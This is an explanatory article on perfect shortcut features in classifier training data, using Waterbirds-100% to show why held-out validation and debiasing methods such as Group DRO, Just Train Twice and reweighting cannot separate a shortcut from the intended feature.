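# Perfect shortcuts: spurious features present in every training example, and why standard debiasing misses them

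## What a perfect shortcut is

In machine learning, a perfect shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct label on every training example but is not what the designers want the model to learn. For example, a network meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds can classify every training picture correctly from the scenery alone if all the waterbirds float on water and all the landbirds stand in forests. Most methods for finding misleading features, or for training models to ignore them, compare examples where the feature predicts the correct label with examples where it predicts the wrong one. When the shortcut is perfect, the training set has no examples of the second kind.

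In supervised classification, each training example, such as a photograph or a sentence, has a label from a short fixed list, and a model learns to predict the label from the input. A feature is any property of the input that might help with this, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of the sky or the presence of a certain word. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to lower its average error over the training examples. The designers usually want the model to use a particular property, the intended feature, such as the bird in a photograph. But nothing in ERM specifies which feature to use, so the model may learn any feature that lowers the error.

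Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The feature such a rule uses is the shortcut feature, or simply the shortcut. Until a model relies on it, they call it a "shortcut opportunity". An older name, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions. Hans failed when he could not see their faces.

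### Waterbirds

The usual test bed is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto water scenes (an ocean or a natural lake) or land scenes (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background and 5% against the other.

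A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so two labels and two kinds of background make four groups. The 240 pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the counterexamples (also called minority or bias-conflicting examples), in which the background is typical of the other label. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, made a harsher version, Waterbirds-100%, with no counterexamples.

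| Group | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds-100%, training | Test set, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

Both training sets contain 4,795 images. The class totals differ slightly because Petryk and colleagues generated a new set with the original code instead of deleting the 240 counterexamples.

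Average accuracy is a poor measure of success here. Waterbirds on land make up barely 1% of the original training set, so a model can misclassify most of them and still have high average accuracy on data with the same mix. Researchers therefore compute accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM, it reached 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in training, and 60.0% on its worst group. The network had fitted every training picture, including the 240 counterexamples, so ordinary training can fail on a group even when the shortcut is imperfect.

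Removing those pictures from training makes accuracy much worse. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a network with ERM once on all four groups and once on only the two matching groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and overall test accuracy fell from 93.6% to 68.4%. (Training settings differ between papers, so their 74.9% is not directly comparable to the earlier 60.0%.) A classifier that identified every background correctly and used nothing else would score zero on the worst group. The network therefore either learned something about the birds or misidentified some of the backgrounds, but the accuracy figures alone don't show which.

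### Perfect, semi-perfect and soft shortcuts

Shortcuts differ in how tightly they go with the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of the field, sort them into three kinds:

- A perfect shortcut occurs in one class only, and in all of that class's examples. Their list includes Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each image carries a small added patch whose shade goes with the digit.
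- A semi-perfect shortcut also occurs in one class only, but some of that class's examples lack it. CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the colour or shape of certain objects goes with the class, is of this kind.
- A soft shortcut goes with one class more often than with others, but has exceptions. The original Waterbirds is soft, since both backgrounds occur with both birds.

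The difference between perfect and semi-perfect shortcuts matters because a semi-perfect shortcut leaves training errors that push the model to learn other features. Suppose a photographer's signature appears on 900 of the 1,101 waterbird pictures in Waterbirds-100% and on no landbird pictures. A signature then identifies a waterbird, but an unsigned picture could show either kind of bird. A model that used only signatures would misclassify the 201 unsigned waterbirds, and ERM would push it to learn something else that identifies them. If all 1,101 pictures were signed, the model could classify every training example correctly from the signature alone, and ERM would no longer push it to learn anything else.

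A shortcut is perfect when its value is enough to predict the label correctly in every training example. People often describe it as a feature "present in every training example", but presence alone is not enough. If the same watermark sat in the corner of every picture, landbirds and waterbirds alike, no model could use it to tell the classes apart. Formally, if *s(x)* is the value of the shortcut in input *x*, there is some fixed function *g* such that the label equals *g(s(x))* for every training example. A shortcut can be perfect even if several of its values lead to the same label, as in Waterbirds-100%, where oceans and lakes both indicate a waterbird.

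The language part of *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for comparing the internal representations of neural networks, distinguishes between a token being present and its value matching the label. It uses five versions of the data, all with an extra token in front of every sentence, which differ in how often the token's value matches the correct label. *ReSi* calls the token a perfect shortcut only in the version where the two always match.

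A number makes the same idea precise. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, define the spurious ratio of a dataset as the share of examples on which a rule based on the shortcut agrees with the true labelling:

*r* = share of examples *x* for which *h(x)* = *h\*(x)*

Here *h* is the shortcut rule ("water means waterbird") and *h\** is the correct one. For the original Waterbirds training set, *r* is 4,555 out of 4,795, or 0.95. It is 1 for Waterbirds-100% and 0.5 for the balanced test set, where the background doesn't help predict the class. If *r* were 0, the shortcut rule would always be wrong. In a two-class task, that is as informative as always being right, because reversing the rule gives the correct answer.

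Papers use several terms for a perfect shortcut. Benoit and colleagues call the case *r* = 1 a complete spurious correlation. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe labels and spurious attributes as "completely correlated", and Petryk and colleagues describe them as "perfectly correlated". "Confounder" is a less suitable synonym, because in the study of causes it means something that brings about two other things and so makes them go together. For example, a bird's anatomy and abilities affect both where it lives and whether people count it as a waterbird. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for that meaning.

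Some definitions exclude perfect shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues describe spurious correlations as misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but not always. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye and colleagues (2024), requires that the same attribute occur with more than one label. This would exclude the backgrounds in Waterbirds-100%, although they mislead a model more than those in the original dataset. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation of exactly one can still be spurious, and that a correlation's strength should not decide whether it counts. They are surely right, and the definition matters in practice because researchers who assume that a spurious correlation fails in some training examples will tend to build debiasing methods that need those examples.

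The intended feature is usually perfect too. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) notes that the bird's body fully determines the label in Waterbirds. Shortcuts are often less reliable, and in the original Waterbirds training set the background matches the label 95% of the time. In Waterbirds-100%, both features are perfect, so a model can fit the training labels with either.

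### The task makes a feature spurious

If both features fit perfectly, something other than fit must make one of them the shortcut. In statistics, the word "spurious" has a causal meaning. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, though changing the tide would not brighten the night. Machine-learning researchers often borrow this language, but they usually mean something closer to "not what we wanted the model to use". Steinmann and colleagues build this into their definition by marking some input features as relevant to a given task and calling any correlation between the label and another feature spurious.

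The same pictures can therefore have different shortcuts, depending on the intended task. Petryk and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds-100% by leaving the training set as it was and changing the validation and test labels from the bird to the background. The background was now the intended feature and the bird was the shortcut. An ordinary network scored 34.3% on its worst group as a bird classifier and 72.9% as a background classifier. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations about it. That is true enough for birds, but less obviously so for a medical scan, where even specialists may not know which visible differences matter.

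Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so a fair sample of bird photographs would show the link. If a photographer's signature appears only on waterbirds, that correlation comes from the photographer or whoever assembled the collection. Both kinds can mislead a model, but correlations in the world usually have exceptions, such as ducks walking on grass. Of the eleven datasets in the survey's list that count as perfect, ten owe their correlation at least partly to sampling. Many of these are research datasets with deliberately planted shortcuts, so the figure does not measure how often perfect shortcuts arise in practice, though it fits the idea that selection removes the last exceptions.

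Filtering alone can create a perfect shortcut. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of genuine restaurant reviews from which the experimenters kept only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not. They put 4,279 counterexamples, such as complaints about the ambiance and praise for the food that doesn't mention it, into a separate test set. In the 4,038 reviews left for training, a mention of ambiance always meant a positive verdict.

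### Held-out test data

Developers usually check whether a model has learned the wrong thing by shuffling their data, setting part of it aside, training on the rest and testing the model on the part it has not seen. This catches memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training pictures will do badly on new ones, but it does not catch a perfect shortcut. If developers set aside a random fifth of the Waterbirds-100% training pictures, every waterbird in that fifth is on water too, so a model that looks only at backgrounds can score 100% on it.

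Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. These rules give the same answers on test images from the same source, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network learned.

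A validation set, which developers use to choose between models, will not reveal a shortcut that it shares with the training set. *SpurBreast* (2025), a collection of breast MRI scans for studying this problem, has training and validation sets in which every positive image has one property and every negative image has another. A model can use this difference to score well on both sets, and its failure appears only on test scans without the correlation.

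The low Waterbirds scores reported above are visible only because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation and test sets so that each type of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. They stress that a typical project would divide up the skewed data it has. They could balance theirs because they composed the pictures themselves, but they could not balance the face photographs and sentence pairs in the same study. It also helped that they knew to vary the background. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand. The label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would show whether the classifier had learned the animal or the scenery, but no random split of the original collection contains that picture, however large the collection is.

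## Why the training data cannot separate the shortcut from the intended feature

The pictures and labels in Waterbirds-100% would be the same whether its designers wanted a model to recognize the bird or the background. A training procedure cannot determine from them which feature was intended, so reweighting the pictures, sorting them into groups or collecting more from the same source does not help.

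### The argument

Let *f* be the intended rule, which classifies by the bird, and *h* the shortcut rule, which classifies by the background.

1. The source of the training data produces only pictures on which *f* and *h* give the same answer.
2. Both rules therefore have the same loss on every training example. They also have the same average loss, the same loss under any weighting of the examples, and the same validation score if the validation pictures come from the same source.
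3. A training procedure takes in pictures and labels and returns a model. The pictures and labels would be identical if the designers had intended *h*, so the procedure would return the same model (or the same mix of models, if it uses random numbers).
4. Now take target pictures on which *f* and *h* disagree. With two classes, one rule is right exactly where the other is wrong. A model that agrees with *f* on a share *a* of these pictures agrees with *h* on the remaining 1 − *a*. So no procedure can beat a coin flip on them under both intentions.

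Petryk and colleagues reported two worst-group scores, one for classifying birds and one for classifying backgrounds, that add up to more than 100%. One trained network could not have produced both scores, so they appear to conflict with step 4. But the experimenters had also swapped the validation labels, and the argument does not cover the extra information in a validation set with counterexamples. That information may have led to the choice of a different network, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

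A model with two weights shows why the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, cannot separate the bird from the background. Let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *s* be +1 for water and −1 for land. The model computes the score *w_b b* + *w_s s* and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. In every training example *b* = *s*, so the score is (*w_b* + *w_s*)*b*, and the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. The weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) therefore give the same loss on every example. The gradient is also the same for both weights, so each example changes them by the same amount. On a waterbird on land, the three pairs give scores of 1, −1 and 5, so only the pair that relies entirely on the background misclassifies the bird.

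D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Similarly, the data here determine *w_b* + *w_s* but not the difference between the two weights.

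Real networks rarely reach zero loss, so the argument needs a version with some slack. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set of a data distribution *p* as

*F^ε* = { *f* in *F* : *L_p(f)* ≤ *ε* }

where *F* is the set of all models under consideration, *L_p(f)* is the expected loss of *f* on data from *p*, and *ε* is a small tolerance. If the loss is the error rate, two members of the set can disagree on at most a share 2*ε* of the source data, since in a two-class task they differ only where one of them is wrong. With a tolerance of 1%, that is one picture in fifty. On target data there is no such limit, and two members may disagree about every waterbird on land. Lee and colleagues conclude that the source data alone give insufficient reason to prefer any member of the set.

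All this assumes that the intended feature fits the labels as well as the shortcut does. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the best predictor on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. Their examples include a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn the markings around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the image, so a model that ignored the ink would have predicted the labels less well. A perfect shortcut can cause either problem. Waterbirds-100% is underspecified because the bird determines the label. But if 5% of a set of scans were too blurred to show the diagnosis, and a hospital's stamp always matched it, the stamp would fit the labels strictly better than the anatomy. More data from the same hospital would only add evidence that the stamp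 was the better predictor.

### Built-in preferences

The training data do not determine which of the two rules the network learns, so the outcome depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some rules rather than others. This bias comes from the network's architecture, its starting weights, the optimiser and any earlier training on other data. Depending on that bias, the network may still learn the intended rule.

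The two-weight model has such a preference. Suppose *s* takes the values +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent then moves *w_s* three times as far as *w_b*, so the background contributes nine times as much to the score as the bird. If *b* is the larger number, the bird dominates instead, and the model classifies every waterbird on land correctly without having trained on one. This can happen by luck, and a designer can try to arrange it, but data from the training source cannot confirm that it has happened. D'Amour and colleagues found that even pipelines identical except for the random seed could produce models with different shortcuts.

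### Methods that reweight examples

Most debiasing methods try to change the preference by giving some examples more weight than others. Step 2 shows that this cannot break the tie, because if *f* and *h* have equal loss on each example, they have equal loss under any set of weights. The problem arises at a different stage in each method, and some methods fail silently by reducing to ordinary training.

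Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, is the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on the original Waterbirds. It requires a group label for every training example and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups *g* of (1/*n_g*) × (sum of the losses in group *g*)

where *n_g* is the number of examples in the group. In Waterbirds-100%, two of the four groups have *n_g* = 0, so their average loss is 0/0. A programmer can drop them from the maximum, but the remaining groups are all the landbirds and all the waterbirds. The method then balances the two classes, and a background classifier has zero loss on both. Sagawa and colleagues describe the aim as good performance on any mixture of the training groups. No mixture of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water contains a waterbird on land, so the balanced test set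 lies outside what the method covers.

They also propose adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a constant to tune, because models tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples. The added term is 0.13*C* for the 56 waterbirds on land in the original dataset and 0.017*C* for the 3,498 landbirds on land. For an empty group it is infinite whatever the model predicts, so training cannot reduce it.

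A simpler remedy weights each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, *n*/(4*n_g*), for *n* examples in four groups, with *n_g* examples in group *g*. In the original Waterbirds, each waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4 and each landbird on land gets 0.34. Waterbirds-100% has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so the formula divides by zero for both groups.

Other methods do without group labels and try to find the counterexamples from a model's mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train a network with ERM for a limited number of steps, *T*. They collect the training examples it gets wrong into an error set *E*, and then train a second network on

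*λ* × (sum of the losses in *E*) + (sum of the losses outside *E*)

with *λ* greater than 1. The idea is that a briefly trained network will have learned the backgrounds, so that its mistakes will mostly be counterexamples. They limit *T* partly to avoid "an empty error set", which a network can produce by memorising the training data. With a perfect shortcut, the network does not have to memorise anything. Once it has learned the backgrounds it makes no mistakes, *E* is empty, and the second round of training is ordinary ERM.

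Stopping sooner would leave some mistakes, but on pictures the network finds hard for some other reason, such as a lake hidden by reeds. Giving such a picture extra weight could teach the network to rely on the bird or to recognise reeds, since either would lower the loss. Liu and colleagues choose *T* and *λ* by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. If that set contains counterexamples, it supplies the missing information by itself. If it comes from the same source as the training data, two of its groups are also empty.

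Learning from Failure, which Liu and colleagues use as a comparison, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is (1 − *p^q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by *p^q*, so the network concentrates on examples it already finds easy. The second network gives each example the weight

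*W* = *loss_B* / (*loss_B* + *loss_D*)

where *loss_B* is the biased network's loss on the example and *loss_D* is the second network's own. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. A counterexample on which the biased network has a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.8, and an ordinary example on which it has a loss of 0.05 gets 0.09. In Waterbirds-100% every example is of the ordinary kind. The weights are then all about the same, and multiplying the whole loss by one number does not change which model minimises it.

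Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) noticed in *Echoes* that biased networks of this sort end up memorising the counterexamples, which hides them. Their fix is to shrink an example's weight each time the biased network misclassifies it, then train the target network on the inverse of those weights. An example that the biased network never misclassifies keeps its starting weight of 1, so its weight for the target network is also 1. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses the memorisation to find the exceptions. It alters each training image slightly after training has finished, and treats the images whose predicted label flips as the memorised exceptions. When the background predicts the label correctly in every training image, there are no exceptions to memorise, so any flips must have another cause.

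*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features shared by examples of different classes that a model assigns to the same class. It therefore also requires the model to make mistakes, in this case on held-out data. A model that classifies by background makes no mistakes on held-out images from Waterbirds-100%.

### Clustering, retraining and invariance

A network's outputs early in training can reveal groups even before there are clear mistakes. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a small two-layer network and show that, in the first steps, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to

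- size of the intended feature squared × *n_c*/*n*
- size of the shortcut squared × (*n_{c,s}* − *n_{c′,s}*)/*n*

where *n_c* is the number of examples in class *c*, *n_{c,s}* is the number of those that have shortcut value *s*, and *n_{c′,s}* is the number with the same shortcut value in the other class. For waterbirds and water in the original dataset, the two fractions are 1,113/4,795 = 0.23 and (1,057 − 184)/4,795 = 0.18. The shortcut pulls a waterbird on water towards the correct label and a waterbird on land towards the wrong one. The outputs for the two groups drift apart, and this makes them separable.

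SPARE clusters the examples within each class by these early outputs and samples each example with a probability that falls as its cluster grows. In Waterbirds-100%, the shortcut shifts the outputs for every waterbird in the same direction, so the natural cluster is the whole class. A clustering program may still split the class, perhaps into oceans and lakes, but SPARE would then be balancing two groups that both contain only waterbirds on water. In the formulas, the bird also loses a small advantage because both fractions are now 1,101/4,795, so which feature contributes more depends only on the size of each.

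Newer work relies on the same assumption. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, divide each class into a majority that has the shortcut and a minority that conflicts with it. They prove that if the shortcut is strong enough, there is an early period in which majority examples have an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a coin-flip prediction, and minority examples have a loss above it. With a perfect shortcut there is no minority, so every example falls below log 2. The method in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explicitly checks whether it has found both a majority and a minority in each class, and leaves out any class where it has not. If it separated Waterbirds-100% cleanly by background, it would leave out both classes.

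Last-layer retraining is based on the assumption that an ordinary network has learned about birds as well as backgrounds, and that only its final layer combines them badly. It keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final layer on data with equal-sized groups. The largest balanced subset of the original Waterbirds training set has 224 pictures, 56 from each group. For Waterbirds-100%, that subset is empty. Balanced data from elsewhere would work, but it would have to contain counterexamples to the shortcut.

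Invariant risk minimisation uses data from several environments, such as X-rays from several hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. It can detect a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time in one hospital and 70% in another. When there are no natural environments, methods such as EIIL, in Yang and colleagues' account, divide the training data to maximise the differences between the parts. If the shortcut is perfect, no division can make its relation to the label differ between parts, because background and label match in every picture. The background is then as invariant as the bird.

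Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a simple statistical model in which the shortcut in environment *e* equals *μ_e* times the label plus random noise. They prove that if *μ_e* is the same in all environments, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. The noise makes this a soft shortcut, meaning one with exceptions, rather than a perfect one. So invariance alone cannot separate even a shortcut with many exceptions from the invariant features if the exceptions are equally common in every environment.

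When the environments do differ, and under some further conditions, the number of examples needed in each is proportional to 1/*γ*², where *γ* measures how much the shortcut varies between environments, so halving *γ* quadruples the number. When Zhou and colleagues raised *γ* from 0.1 to 0.6 in simulations, the share of invariant features that their procedure correctly identified rose from 20% to 100%. If these runs used their default setting, with 4 invariant features among 20, random guessing would also give 20%.

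### Independence penalties

A designer who knows that the background is the problem might try to remove it from the network's internal representation of the picture. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) does this with a penalty that grows with the difference between the representations of pictures with one background and those of pictures with the other. The penalty is zero if the representation is statistically independent of the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes adversarial training, which has a similar purpose. A second classifier is trained to predict the shortcut from the representation, while the network is trained to produce a representation that makes the label easy to predict and the shortcut hard to predict.

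In Waterbirds-100%, "water" and "waterbird" apply to exactly the same training pictures. A representation that is independent of the background is therefore independent of the label too, and a classifier using it can do no better than answer "landbird" every time, which is right for 77% of the training pictures and wrong for every waterbird. In adversarial training, the label classifier and the background classifier have the same targets, so no representation can help one and hinder the other. A weaker penalty gives a compromise between predicting the label and removing it, but it still penalizes the bird as much as the background. This is because the penalty depends only on how well the representation separates pictures with water from pictures without it, and both features separate them.

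Penalizing any dependence between the representation and the background is too strict, because waterbirds really do differ from landbirds and the background matches the label in every training example. Applying the penalty separately within each class has no effect. All the waterbirds in the training set are on water and all the landbirds are on land, so neither class has a second background to compare. Every representation therefore meets the condition, including one that encodes only the background.

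### Labelling the shortcut, and the overlap condition

Makar and colleagues do not apply their penalty to the raw data. They first reweight the examples to imitate a population in which label and shortcut are unrelated, and they show that the penalty gives biased results without this step. An example with label *y* and shortcut value *v* gets the weight

*u(y, v)* = *P(y)P(v)* / *P(y, v)*

The numerator is how common the combination would be if bird and background were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in the training data. Calculating the fraction requires a background label for every training picture.

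| Group | Waterbirds, pictures | Weight *u* | Waterbirds-100%, pictures | Weight *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 3,694 | 0.77 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 0 | undefined |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 0 | undefined |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 1,101 | 0.23 |

If bird type and background were independent in Waterbirds-100%, with each type and background as common as it is now, 35% of the pictures would show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The training set has no such pictures, so reweighting its examples cannot supply them, however large the weights. Labelling the backgrounds does not change this, because when the shortcut is perfect, the background labels duplicate the class labels. The labels can still help designers notice the problem, since a table of bird type against background would have two empty cells.

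Makar and colleagues call this requirement the overlap assumption, meaning that every combination of label and shortcut that would occur under independence must have some probability of occurring in the training distribution. The term comes from causal inference, where it is also called positivity. To estimate what a drug does, a researcher needs treated and untreated patients of each relevant kind. If doctors gave the drug to all the severely ill patients and to nobody else, the researcher cannot use any statistical adjustment to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being severely ill. D'Amour and colleagues make this connection when they trace underspecified failures to "a lack of positivity".

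Biologists face the same problem, which they call batch confounding. If a laboratory measures gene activity in all its tumour samples in March and all its healthy samples in April, any difference between the two sets could come from the disease or from a new bottle of reagent. The usual correction subtracts each batch's average, which here also removes the average difference between tumour and healthy tissue, just as the unconditional independence penalty removes information about the bird. The laboratory can prevent this by including both kinds of tissue in each batch. After the fact, it can only measure more samples or rely on outside knowledge, such as which genes the disease is known not to affect.

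### None in the sample, or none in the population

The argument so far assumes a source that never produces a counterexample, but a developer with a real dataset knows only that it hasn't produced one yet. If counterexamples make up a share *p* of the source and the examples are independent random draws, the chance of finding none among *n* examples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 4,795 examples, the bound is 3/4,795, or about 0.06%, so a source in which one picture in 1,600 is a counterexample could plausibly have produced a sample with none.

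The bound is looser for each class separately. With 1,101 waterbirds and none on land, as many as 0.27% of waterbirds in the source could still be on land. The bound also depends on random sampling. When someone has filtered the data, as Petryk and colleagues did in effect by generating only matching pictures, the true share is zero and the rule of three is unnecessary.

If 0.06% of the source were counterexamples, the data could in principle distinguish *f* from *h*, because the two would no longer have equal loss. In practice this would help little, since a background classifier would still be right 99.94% of the time. Setting aside a fifth of a dataset this size would give 959 test pictures, with a 55% chance that none is a counterexample. To collect 56 waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, as many as the smallest group in the original Waterbirds, a developer would have to label about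 90,000 pictures, and more if the true share is below the bound. If 5% of the source were counterexamples, 59 random pictures would give a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding counterexamples in a different source is usually far less work than collecting more pictures from the same one.

Labelling errors make rare counterexamples even harder to use. If annotators mislabel 1% of 4,795 pictures, about 48 pictures will seem to contradict the background rule. A method that gives extra weight to the examples a model gets wrong would upweight these pictures along with any real counterexamples.

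### A few counterexamples

Adding one correctly labelled photograph of a waterbird on land to Waterbirds-100% would make every formula in this section defined for that group. But the photograph's weight under Makar and colleagues' formula would be about 849, so what the model learns about waterbirds on land would depend on that one bird's species, pose and lighting. Makar and colleagues note that reweighting in general makes estimates highly variable, which is one reason they add the penalty.

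A network can also memorise the exception and keep using the background for everything else. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training with Group DRO fitted every counterexample, as ERM had, and when a model has no training loss, Group DRO has no worst group to improve. Group DRO did better when they kept the networks from fitting every example, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early.

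| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

When regularized, ERM did poorly on the rare groups because they hardly affect the average loss it minimizes. Group DRO did better because it minimizes the loss of the worst group. The 56 waterbirds on land were enough for a worst-group accuracy of about 85% with a method designed to use them. Yang and colleagues report 90.4% for last-layer retraining on balanced data from the training set, compared with 62.6% for ERM. These figures don't establish the minimum number of counterexamples needed, which depends on how varied the examples are and on what the network had already learned about birds before training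 on them.

Semi-perfect shortcuts are a half-way case. With the photographer's signature, which marks most waterbirds and no landbirds, three of the four groups have members: signed waterbirds, unsigned waterbirds and unsigned landbirds. Group DRO has a group to work on, Just Train Twice will find the unsigned waterbirds among a signature classifier's mistakes, and both will push the network to learn something besides the signature. (For *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), a spurious correlation is perfect when certain groups are entirely absent from the training set, a description loose enough to include this case.)

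The fourth group, signed landbirds, is still empty, so Makar and colleagues' weight is undefined for it. The rule "answer waterbird if the picture is signed or the bird looks like a waterbird" is correct on all three groups in the training set, as is the intended rule, so the argument in steps also applies to this pair of rules. Upweighting the unsigned waterbirds can make a network learn about birds, but it cannot make the network stop using the signature, and the network may still classify a landbird that the photographer signs next year as a waterbird.

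## Which feature a network learns when both fit the data

When two rules fit every training example, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In experiments where several features predict the label equally well, networks usually learn the one easiest to extract from the input. Shortcuts such as colours and backgrounds are often easy to extract. A theorem from June 2026 gives the most complete account so far of how this happens, but only for a small network and artificial data.

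### A shortcut against an XOR rule

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a network from its random starting weights through training. Each input is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1.

- The first two entries determine the label, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. This rule, called exclusive-or or XOR, is the intended feature. Neither entry on its own carries any information about the label.
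- The third entry is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability 1 − *λ*, so *λ* is the share of counterexamples.
- The other *d* − 3 entries are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each batch of new examples.

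The main theorem covers a "maximally strong" correlation, meaning that *λ* is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of counterexamples shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. The definitions exclude *λ* = 0, so the shortcut is never strictly perfect. But *λ* can be arbitrarily close to zero, small enough that a whole training run would almost certainly contain no counterexample. The theorem therefore applies to training data that look exactly like data with a perfect shortcut.

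Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, every neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that helps predict the label.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow by a constant factor per step, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, or 100 for inputs with 10,000 entries. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction matches the shortcut on almost every input.
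3. In the last phase, which takes up most of the training, the shortcut suppresses the XOR rule. An example's influence on the weights depends on its margin, which is the network's score multiplied by the label. A large positive margin means a confident correct answer and leaves almost no gradient. The shortcut gives nearly every example a large margin, so the gradient that would teach the XOR rule shrinks exponentially.

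Without the shortcut, the network would learn XOR in about this many steps. When the training data contains the shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut holds and 0% on inputs where it fails.

A few more counterexamples can change the outcome. In the last phase, each step changes a shortcut weight *w* by roughly

*η w* (1 − *λ* − *ψ(γ)*)

where *η* is the step size, *γ* is the average size of the margin and *ψ(γ)* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*γ*)). Growth stops when *γ* reaches log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), which is 2.2 with 10% counterexamples and 4.6 with 1%. With no counterexamples, the formula gives no stopping point. In simulations with a large enough *λ*, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons picked up the XOR rule after about 500 steps.

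LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that, in a simplified model of one neuron, the weight on XOR, the intended rule, grows exponentially at a rate of 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), where *λ* is the fraction of counterexamples. The rate is 0.40 with 10% counterexamples, 0.091 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. Cutting the counterexamples from 10% to 0.1% divides this rate by about 29, and the rate falls to zero as the counterexamples disappear.

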